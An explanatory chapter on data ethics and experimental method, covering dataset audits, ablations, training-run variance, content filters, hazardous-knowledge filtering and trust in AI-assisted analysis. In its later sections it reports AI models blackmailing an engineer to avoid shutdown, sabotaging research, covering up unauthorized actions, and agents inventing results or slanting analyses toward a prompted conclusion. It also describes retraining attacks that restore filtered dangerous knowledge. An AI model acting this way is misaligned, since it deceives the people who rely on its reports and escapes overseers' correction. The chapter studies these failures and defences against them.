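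Deleting every copy can hinder research, since researchers may later need the data to understand models trained on them. Crawford and Paglen have called for ways to preserve access without repeating the harm. Except for illegal images, a reasonable compromise for most datasets is to remove the public copy and let researchers apply to use a restricted one.

The sidewalk dataset probably needs only a repair. The city can remove the photograph of the front steps, check the rest for faces that its software missed, and publish a new version. If the city kept a list of everyone who downloaded the old version, it can ask them to delete their copies, as Sony does when someone withdraws from its image dataset, but the city can't make them comply.

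### When the training data are secret

These audits were possible only because the auditors could open the data. Companies that develop large models often don't disclose their training data, so public criticism falls mostly on people who publish their datasets. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of an earlier, smaller LAION collection, criticises how its makers released it but credits them for making it public. It also argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often "a step backwards", because the underlying problems remain and outsiders can no longer study them.

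Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit might encourage secrecy by showing companies the legal risks of openness. They reply that companies were already secretive, which is true but doesn't show that audits won't make them more secretive. Nobody has measured the effect.

Outsiders can learn a little about training data from a finished model. Researchers have got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training data, including personal information. Extracting a passage this way is good evidence that it was in the data, but failing to extract it shows very little, because a model doesn't memorise everything it was trained on. The method also can't produce a count like the 168 résumés, since the passages a model reproduces aren't a random sample.

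Public datasets can be a rough guide to secret ones. If CommonPool contains passports despite its makers' precautions, other large collections from the web probably contain some too. But a company may have filtered its data more or less carefully than CommonPool's makers did, so the numbers from CommonPool can't be applied to that company's data. A company could get reliable numbers without publishing its data by letting independent auditors draw a random sample on the company's computers and publish the counts.

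### Exposing people a second time

An audit can draw attention to the people it is meant to protect. Prabhu and Birhane realised they could identify people in one of the datasets they were examining. They decided not to investigate how often this was possible, because publishing the answer might have encouraged others to try. Instead, they emailed one example to the dataset's curator.

Hong and colleagues disguised the examples they published. They hid faces, rewrote captions and added false details, then checked that a search for the new wording did not lead back to the original. Readers therefore can't check the individual examples, but they can test the overall counts by repeating the work.

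Producing the counts also intruded on people's privacy. To confirm that a résumé was real, the researchers had to find its owner online, so they identified 168 people who didn't know they were in the dataset. The university's ethics board did not regard this as research on human subjects, because the data came from the web. The researchers kept the images on a secure server. They could have stopped at the 805 résumés that looked genuine, but their estimate would then have been easier to dispute.

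Measuring who is in a dataset raises a similar problem, because it requires labelling people by gender or skin colour. Prabhu and Birhane used software that guesses gender from photographs, and admitted the "moral paradox" of doing so in an audit that criticised how datasets classify people. ImageNet's maintainers paid people to label gender, skin colour and age, but decided not to release the labels for individual pictures. They planned a tool that would let users change the demographic balance of a category without seeing those labels.

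Tools that help people find their own pictures can also help others find them. LAION-5B's makers offered a public search page and suggested that people use it to look for their personal information. One person who found their medical records in the dataset asked for them to be removed, and one of the makers replied that removal was up to the website hosting the images.

The city could handle the resident's complaint more discreetly if an auditor gave it the file number privately and reported publicly only that one photograph showed a private home and a recognisable face. The public report doesn't need the picture or the street name.

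## Testing whether a change in the data changes the model

Auditing a dataset can show what it contains, but not what a model learned from it. Suppose the city relabels several hundred photographs based on a workshop with wheelchair users. To see whether the new labels matter, its engineers have to train a model on them and compare it with a model trained on the old ones. This is an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one component and keeps the rest the same.

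### Keeping everything else the same

The two models need the same design, the same settings and the same amount of training. The amount of training is easy to get wrong, because a filter that removes a tenth of the photographs also leaves the model with a tenth less to learn from. A drop in accuracy might then be due to the smaller number of photographs, not to which ones were removed. To correct for this, the engineers could remove a random tenth of the unfiltered set, or show the filtered model some photographs twice.

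They also have to score both models against the same test labels, ideally ones from wheelchair users. If they scored each model against labels made under its own rules, they would be measuring two different things.

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) tests the idea that people learn to avoid "explain me the problem" because they keep hearing "explain the problem to me". The experimenters gave copies of the language model GPT-2 extra training on text in which they had altered this kind of pattern. Over five runs, the score for the model's preference changed by an average of +0.73 when the text strengthened the pattern, −0.43 when it weakened it and −0.29 when it reversed it. Because extra training on any text could have shifted the score, they also trained copies on text that left the pattern alone, and the average change was +0.03. They also checked that GPT-2 had not become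 much worse at predicting ordinary text.

The city should likewise decide in advance which side effects to look for. A model that finds more blocked sidewalks may also raise more false alarms, or do worse in one district. The engineers should then try both models on photographs unlike the relabelled ones, such as ones taken in another city or in winter.

### Chance differences between training runs

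Two models trained on identical data can still differ, because the software fills a model with random numbers before training and shuffles the examples during training. A number called the seed determines these random choices. The table below gives invented accuracy figures for ten sidewalk models, trained with five seeds on each set of labels.

| Seed | Original labels | Revised labels | Difference |
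|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 93.4% | +1.6 points |
| 2 | 93.6% | 92.5% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.1% | +1.7 |
| 4 | 94.0% | 92.9% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 92.7% | 93.6% | +0.9 |
| Average | 92.9% | 93.3% | +0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | |

The average gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the standard deviation (how much the runs vary) in either column. If the ten runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.7 to +1.5 points. An engineer who used only one seed would have reported a clear improvement with seed 1 or harm with seed 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, the city would need about 60 runs of each version, which is practical for a small image model but not for a large language model.

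A gain from better data can be clearly larger than the variation between training runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compares its own collection of web text with a rival, UltraX, by training language models with 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) five times on each, using different random seeds. The average benchmark score was 0.154 for ReScraper and 0.142 for UltraX, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run. The experimenters repeated runs only at this size, the smallest they tested, because pretraining, the initial stage, in which a language model learns from a large amount of text, is expensive.

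Fixing one source of randomness removes little of the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much models' error in predicting text varied over five runs. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

If the intervention involves a random selection, researchers have to repeat the selection as well as the training. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models on random selections from a web collection. For a model with 3.33 billion parameters, the results had a standard deviation of 0.45 points across different selections and 0.09 points across training runs on the same selection. Repeating only the training would have made the result look about five times as precise as it was.

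Many published experiments rely on single runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) defends the use of single runs by taking one model at 90% of its training and finishing it three times with different data. The average score over ten tests varied by only 0.1 points, though scores on some tests varied by up to 0.9. Because the three runs shared most of their training, they probably understate the variation between models trained from scratch. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch with eight random seeds and found large differences in benchmark accuracy.

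A single good training run can make readers too confident that a change in the data helped. Some researchers have reported that language models learn faster if they train first on artificial strings of symbols, such as nested brackets. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran each version three times in several languages. The benefit varied so much between runs of the same version that it did not always appear, although small English models gained fairly consistently. A month later, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated its own most important comparison with three random seeds and found that the main benefit held up. The two results are compatible because the models and languages differed.

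### What early studies of filters found

Most large collections of web text pass through filters before anyone trains a model on them. Two influential studies examined whose writing these filters removed.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied the borrowed list of obscene words that C4's creators had used to filter out pages. They compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

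The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software that assigned the dialects was trained on tweets and may have misjudged many web pages, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

The removed documents were only 8% of the total but contained 21% of the text, or about 42 billion tokens (words or parts of words). On average, they were more than three times as long as the ones that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. A rule that discards a whole page for one word therefore removes a disproportionate share of long documents, whatever they are about.

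Dropping the list would not have made C4 representative. African American English accounts for 0.07% of its documents, and the removal rate implies that the share was only about 0.11% before this filter. Most of the shortage came from what people put on the web, what Common Crawl copied, or C4's other cleaning steps.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied a subtler filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. To prepare data for the language model GPT-3, OpenAI had trained a classifier to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users liked. The researchers rebuilt this classifier from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers.

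Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. Each effect was modest, but they add up. The researchers estimated that a newspaper from a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and the typical home costs $800,000, would score about 12 percentage points higher than one from an entirely rural county, where 20% have degrees and the typical home costs $100,000. Subject matter had even larger effects. An opinion piece about the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food.

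The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. In essays from an English exam, the question an essay answered predicted its score far better than the examiners' marks did. But the demographic factors explained only 14% of the variation in scores between newspapers, and school newspapers are an unusual kind of writing.

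Neither study trained matched models on filtered and unfiltered text. Dodge and colleagues expected that models trained on C4 would work badly for people whose writing the list had removed. That is plausible, but the number of removed documents doesn't measure how much worse the models would be. Gururangan and colleagues left the effects on models' behaviour to later research, though they cite an experiment by Gao (2021) in which aggressive filtering of this kind made models worse at later tasks.

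*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a newer filter that checks only web addresses, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address, so a medical page that mentions sex can pass. But *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a list of blocked sites that includes many harmless ones, because the list's makers cared more about catching every harmful site.

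Maini and colleagues, and a separate team led by Li, later trained models on text with toxic or harmful material removed. Even after safety training, these models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with the material. Counting the removed documents could not have revealed this effect. The researchers suspected that a model needs some exposure to harmful behaviour to avoid it.

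### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

Filtering can work much better when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology texts related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Once the parameters are released, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or take it back.

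The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For a second, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For a third, they used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that seemed harmless. They repeated some text for the filtered models so that all the models had the same amount of training. The full filtering process used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

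The standard multiple-choice test for dangerous knowledge covers harmless facts related to the dangerous ones, but always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore left out items that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also wrote a harder test in which the model had to assess each answer separately, and on this test the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

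The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Circuit breaking, one of the methods applied after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. Its effect wore off even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

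This is strong evidence that removing the text caused the lack of knowledge. The error bars come from repeated attacks, not repeated pretraining, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large effect in more than one filtered model. However, a filtered model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it in a prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, although they think good training material would be hard to obtain.

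The filters also removed a lot of harmless text, and standard tests may miss what a model loses as a result. The models were weaker than others of their size and were not trained as chat assistants. The tests measured the models' knowledge but not what anyone could do with it.

The researchers also added documents with deliberately wrong biology, expecting them to confuse the model. These documents gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

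O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits both their results and those on toxic text, but they formed it after seeing the results.

### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

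If filtering cannot remove a bad tendency, developers can add data meant to teach a better one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). In fictional test scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes sabotaged research, framed people for crimes or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these tests after training on different kinds of data.

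| Added training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

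The advice conversations looked least like the test, since the AI only talked to somebody and took no action. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. It also produced the best overall result on a separate assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test, by contrast, lowered the test score but did not improve the model's behaviour on the wider assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because developers lose a warning sign while the underlying problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without such dilemmas.

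The researchers conclude that explaining why an action is right can work better than demonstrating it. Their ablation gives this some support. To produce the advice conversations, Claude drafted answers and rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. But the rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the explanations. A better test would keep the advice the same and delete only the reasons.

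Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits survived a later stage of training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about badly behaved AIs made a model worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, documents about good and bad AIs led to much the same scores. The two results may differ partly because Anthropic's later training was itself meant to make models harmless, while OpenAI's was meant to improve reasoning.

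The same data can also affect different models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical training in good behaviour. The models ended up with different values because their earlier training had used different documents about how they should behave. An ablation therefore measures a dataset's effect on a particular model at a particular stage of training, and the result may not hold for another model or stage.

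In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, saw a growing need to find the causes of such misconduct and to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour. Anthropic had been using its improved methods since Claude Opus 4.5. The incidents do not prove that these methods failed, because the models might have behaved worse without them. The May experiments are good evidence that the effects of some training data carry over to new situations better than those of others, but much weaker evidence that the effects of any data carry over far enough.

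More thorough testing is becoming easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods and data to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and checked that the models had kept most of their general ability. The methods passed these checks and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This approach works only for faults that people already know how to measure.

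### Changing the model or its use instead

Better data are not always the best remedy. Changing what a model predicts did more for the hospital than collecting more records would have. Pretraining is also slow and expensive, so a developer who finds a fault in a finished model will usually look for a quicker fix.

A developer can also design a model so that its knowledge is easier to control. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic describes a way to confine knowledge with both good and dangerous uses to separate parts of a model, which a company can switch on or off. The company could then give a vaccine researcher access to knowledge that it withholds from a stranger. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data removes it for both, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could let trusted users look it up in a separate library.

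These methods depend on someone controlling the model after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit what users see, watch for misuse and correct mistakes the same day. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove such controls, so the case for removing hazardous text before training is strongest for these models. Using both approaches makes sense where possible, and in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the broadest protection.

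For the sidewalk project, the right remedy depends on the mistake. If the model classifies steep ramps as passable because annotators did, the city should fix the labels. If a parked car hides the curb, the route planner should mark the curb as unknown and let wheelchair users report what they find.

### Questions that an ablation cannot answer

These experiments support a main claim of critical data studies, that choices about data have consequences. Removing a chosen set of documents left a model lacking information about a subject, and rewriting the answers in a small dataset greatly changed how another model behaved. The experiments also show that the consequences are hard to predict. Someone reasoning carefully from a dataset's contents would probably not have expected that removing toxic text could make a model easier to provoke.

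Researchers can show that a filter contains judgements about whose writing is valuable without training a model. Gururangan and colleagues did this for one filter by using it to score newspapers. Whether those judgements make a model worse for rural students is a separate question, which researchers could answer by comparing matched models.

Other claims do not depend on model performance. A person whose résumé ended up in CommonPool has a complaint even if removing it would not change any benchmark score, and so do annotators who earn too little to live on. Paullada and colleagues concluded in 2021 that filtering data and adjusting models do not fully address the wider problems with how the field uses data, and the newer experiments give no reason to revise that conclusion.

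Ablations can still inform decisions about consent by showing how respecting it would affect accuracy. The city could train one set of models on all its photographs and another without those whose subjects object. If accuracy fell, the city would know how many new photographs it had to commission. If accuracy stayed the same, it would have no practical reason to keep the picture of the resident's front steps.

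## Deciding whether to trust an analysis

Suppose the city's engineers have finished their experiments and present the sidewalk model to the transport department. The managers didn't train the model and couldn't repeat the work. They look at some slides, ask a few questions and decide whether wheelchair users will depend on it. They might trust an analysis they shouldn't, or reject one they should trust.

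### A researcher inside the team

In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) followed how people at one company made such decisions. Their study draws on the same six months of fieldwork and 50-plus interviews as the account of CarCorp's search for good leads. Passi worked at the company as a data scientist, and the company knew from the start that the main purpose was research. Passi led two projects, which the study leaves out, and took part in several others.

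Doing the job gave Passi access that outsiders seldom get, but it also affected what people said. Data scientists were surprised when a colleague asked them to explain routine work. Business staff avoided criticising the data science team and said things like "maybe the problem is on our side". Passi had to assure them that no criticism would reach the team or its managers. They were probably at least as reluctant to criticise the team in meetings as they were in research interviews.

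### Two disappointing scores

One project was for a subsidiary that sells online customer management services to businesses such as dental and veterinary practices. The subsidiary wanted to predict which customers were about to cancel, known as "churn". David (a pseudonym), a data scientist, built a model from two years of monthly subscription records. Another data scientist, Max, built one from logs of what customers did on the platform, which the company overwrote every day. The team reported an "accuracy" of about 20% for David's model and 30% for Max's. The director of data science was disappointed in both, and a business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% said the project had "shattered" those expectations.

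The word "accuracy" made the scores hard to interpret. According to a footnote, the team's figure was not the usual proportion of correct answers but the proportion of customers flagged as likely to leave who really did leave. Statisticians call this precision, and usually report it with recall:

Precision = leavers the model flagged / all customers it flagged

Recall = leavers the model flagged / all customers who left

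Whether 30% precision is good depends on what share of customers leave. If 5% do, picking customers at random would give 5% precision, and Max's model would be six times better. If 25% do, the model would hardly be worth having. Nobody mentions this rate in the discussions that Passi and Jackson quote. The project manager argued instead that even poor results were "more than what you know now". But the company already contacted customers every month, so the model had to beat the company's existing way of choosing them.

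The scores did not improve, but the team became less concerned about them. It replaced its yes-or-no labels with a list ranking customers by their probability of leaving, which the director said would "deemphasize the 30%". Ranking customers does not improve the predictions, but it makes them more useful because staff can start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time.

### Precision, recall and the cost of a call

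The subsidiary's chief technology officer cared more about recall. In an interview, he said it would be "gold" to contact 2,700 customers a month and be sure that they included all 500 who were going to leave. Reaching the same 500 by contacting only 1,000 customers would be even better, he said. Recall is 100% in both cases, but precision is 18.5% (500 of 2,700) for the first list and 50% (500 of 1,000) for the second. The first list has lower precision than either of the models that had disappointed the team.

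Whether the difference matters depends on what each contact costs. Suppose one in five leavers would stay if contacted, and each customer who stays is worth $500. Contacting a leaver is then worth $100 on average. The table compares emails at 10 cents each with phone calls at $30 each, and adds an invented shorter list that misses 100 of the leavers.

| Customers contacted | Leavers reached | Precision | Recall | Net gain by email | Net gain by phone |
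|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 500 | 18.5% | 100% | $49,730 | −$31,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 100% | $49,900 | $20,000 |
| 600 | 400 | 66.7% | 80% | $39,940 | $22,000 |

With emails, the extra 1,700 contacts cost only $170, so the company should worry about missing leavers and hardly at all about precision. With phone calls, the longest list loses money, and the shortest is the most profitable even though it misses a fifth of the leavers. Extending the list from 600 customers to 1,000 reaches 100 more leavers, who are worth $10,000, so the 400 extra contacts are worthwhile only if each costs less than $25.

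The executive wanted high recall first and higher precision later. The data scientists instead tuned their models for specificity, the proportion of loyal customers that a model correctly leaves unflagged, and believed this would serve both aims. For a given model, flagging fewer loyal customers requires a stricter cut-off, which never catches more leavers and usually catches fewer. The team was therefore pursuing the executive's second goal at the expense of the first.

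### When results match what people believe

The team presented its results to two business analysts, along with a list of the factors that had most influenced the models, including whether a customer had switched on email and voice services and how much the customer used the platform. Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful. In an hour-long meeting, people mentioned the performance scores once and did not look at any customer's account. When the director asked whether the results matched their intuition, one analyst replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on."

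A familiar list of factors is weak evidence that a model can be trusted. Checking the factors can expose an absurd model, such as one that relies on customer ID numbers. But a model can use sensible factors and still be wrong about most of the customers it flags, as both of these models were.

The analysts then asked why a factor they considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager suggested that the company might already be giving it so much attention that it no longer predicted who would leave. That is possible, but nobody tested it. If people treat a match with their expectations as support for the model and a mismatch as a discovery, no list could be evidence against the model. On another project, business staff rejected a model because its results only confirmed what they already knew.

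The analysts agreed to a pilot test to see whether using the predictions reduced cancellations. This was a much better check than their intuition, provided they compared the customers they contacted with similar customers they did not contact.

### A false alarm and a convenient deletion

The second project, on car loans for people with poor credit, appears to be the CarCorp one under another name. It shows how people decide whether to believe data. Max noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, assumed that such people would not need this kind of loan, and wanted to "fix" the records. The director and the company's chief technology officer stopped him, explaining that someone with a good salary may have large debts or a past bankruptcy. If Max had worked alone, he might have removed thousands of genuine applicants.

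Max later removed every applicant in the 476–525 range, whom the model struggled to place above or below the 500 cut-off, and reported an accuracy of 76%. He admitted that this was an imperfect solution. That figure was also a poor guide to how the model would work in practice, because the company did not know the credit range of most applicants and so could not exclude the difficult ones.

The 76% was also precision, the proportion of people labelled "above 500" who really were. The right comparison is with the proportion of the remaining applicants who were above 500. If that was 70%, labelling all of them "above 500" would have given 70% precision. Passi and Jackson instead compare the 76% with 50%, as if the alternative were tossing a coin.

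The business team had a different complaint. Max had used a neural network, whose individual decisions are hard to explain, and he thought explaining them was "not that important". A business project manager felt the presentation amounted to asking "do you like these numbers?" The director proposed "implicit trust" in the model followed by "explicit verification" in a pilot test, but the business team did not trust the model enough even for that.

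People's trust in both projects depended little on how well the model worked. The analysts who accepted the churn results had seen a reassuring list, and the business team that turned down the loan model had not seen a satisfying explanation. The team was probably right to be cautious, given the deleted applicants, but it would have learned more from a small pilot than from an explanation of the neural network. Trusting an analysis means being willing to act on it, so an analysis deserves trust when it would pass the checks that matter for that action.

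### Repeating the work and discussing it

Passi and Jackson distinguish two ways of holding an analysis to account. The first is "algorithmic witnessing", in which people with technical skills retrace the procedure and reproduce the model or its results. The term echoes "virtual witnessing", historians' name for how early experimenters wrote up their work so that readers could judge it without having been there. The second is "deliberative accountability", in which people with different expertise discuss whether the analysis is good enough, each by their own standards.

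Witnessing can confirm a mistake. Anyone who reran Max's code would have got 76% again, because the code left out the same applicants. Reproducing a result reveals bugs and invented numbers, but it reveals a bad decision only if the person doing it questions each step.

Deliberation exposed the misunderstanding about salaries, which rerunning the analysis would not have done. But it can let people substitute status for evidence. Business teams trusted results more when they came from senior analysts and scientists, and data scientists trusted a dataset more if it came from a business analyst than from a data engineer.

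These episodes come from one company, and Passi and Jackson chose the two projects because they illustrated the tensions well. Their study examined how people came to trust results, but not how often that trust was justified.

Clients can also trust a data scientist before there is any analysis to check. For *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists who work for clients in companies and universities. The data scientists first built a reputation, since clients hire people they already trust. They then had to learn the client's constraints, which could include a method or dataset the client had already chosen. Next, they worked out the real question with the client, and the two sides exchanged enough knowledge to understand each other. Many clients called the analysis "magic" because they did not see or understand it. Finally,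 the data scientists helped clients cope with unwelcome results.

A client who sees the analysis as magic can judge it only by the analyst's manner and whether they like the answer. Data scientists also often depend on the client for their pay. In universities, for example, a client's research grant may cover part of an analyst's salary. This creates a temptation to soften bad news, but interviews with ten data scientists and none of their clients cannot show how often this happens.

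### Many analysts, one dataset

Even careful analysts with no client to please can reach different answers. In 2018, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* reported on 29 teams that used the same records to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from 11% lower than light-skinned players' odds to nearly three times as high. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors.

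Some of the disagreement between the red-card project's teams may have arisen because they were answering different questions. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later study of the same kind, sociologists who re-examined the project found that its teams had interpreted the question in four different ways. Problem formulation can cause the same kind of disagreement when people haven't agreed on what to measure.

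Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They promised everyone co-authorship whatever they found, which removed an obvious incentive for bias. Of the teams' 1,253 usable estimates, a little over half did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

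The organisers catalogued 107 common features of the analyses and the analysts, but these features left 95.2% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. The analysts' expertise and prior opinions made no clear difference. After seeing everyone else's results, no team chose to change its own, although some had to when the organisers found mistakes in their code.

Whether politics influenced these results is now in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, re-examined the same experiment and concluded that researchers' views on immigration had affected what they found. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced that result to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically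 significant. For now, the reported bias is a weak basis for dismissing anyone's findings because of their politics.

Immigration and welfare may be an unusually difficult topic. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data for each. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same estimate as the original, but 74% led to the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The direction of a typical result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

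Agreement between analysts is also limited as evidence, because any flaw in the data they share affects all of their analyses. A hundred teams could have agreed that the hospital's software predicted cost well without any of them asking whether it should predict cost.

### When AI agents do the analysis

Assembling dozens of teams to repeat an analysis takes months or years. AI agents, which write and run their own code, can now repeat it hundreds of times in a day. This makes it easier to find out how fragile a result is, but also easier to keep trying until a convenient answer turns up.

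Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card one. An AI auditor that could read each agent's full record rejected a third of the analyses, some because the agent had invented its results. Agents told to search aggressively for supporting evidence endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. The auditor caught many of the worst analyses, which narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

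Two experiments on the immigration question produced conflicting results about how much an agent's stated beliefs matter. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a short paragraph of pro- or anti-immigration views and told them all to be rigorous. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round but diverged in later rounds, and agents tended to report an analysis that suited their assigned view. When an early estimate was negative, an anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent suspected a confounding factor and changed the method. The groups diverged even when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

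Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that an anti-immigration prompt changed agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. The most likely reason their results differ from those of Miao and colleagues is that Miao's agents had to pick one analysis out of 100, which gave their assigned beliefs much more opportunity to affect the result, though the two teams also used different models. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, explicitly asking for supportive findings did change the conclusions. The share of Claude Code's reports that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, so someone who checked only the numbers would not have noticed the problem.

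Reading the final report is a poor way to decide whether to trust an analysis. In Miao and colleagues' study, which covered four questions, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI review for serious errors. Human experts reviewed 40 of them, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31. Most of the analyses were defensible individually, but the reviewers could not see the other 99 that each agent had tried.

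Miao and colleagues propose reporting an "m-value", the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme. If 6 of 200 plausible analyses did so, the m-value would be 0.03. By this measure, 13.5% of the human analyses in the immigration study were among the most extreme 5%. This could mean that people picked extreme results, or that the agents supplying the list of plausible analyses overlooked some that people would use.

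In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) found such a gap when they had 150 agents analyse stock market data. The agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had, and disagreed mostly over a few choices. For example, whether they measured trading volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in one set of estimates. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports made their answers converge, but largely because the agents copied those reports, so agreement among agents that have seen each other's work is not independent confirmation.

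The same researchers then had agents list the reasonable ways to analyse ten published studies, discard the invalid ones before seeing any results, and run the rest. They reproduced the original estimates for all ten papers. The direction of the effects mostly held up, but statistical significance often did not, and in five papers a specific claim that the result was robust failed when tested on the paper's own data. This cost tens of dollars per paper, so a team that can afford an AI analysis can usually afford to test how much the answer depends on its analytic choices.

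### Who checks, and who is responsible

*What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the skills researchers need, found that studies consistently hold people responsible for judging AI-assisted analyses. But the people responsible may be unable to judge them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI analyses of sales data. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who did best. Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, five of the ten noticed that the AI had tested only $1,000 when it was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200.

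In a second survey with 18 people, eight of the nine who saw the same analysis broken into clear steps noticed the flaw. When the page also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it. The samples are tiny and the AI was an older model, Llama 3.1. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this does not make the remaining ones easier for a marketing manager to spot.

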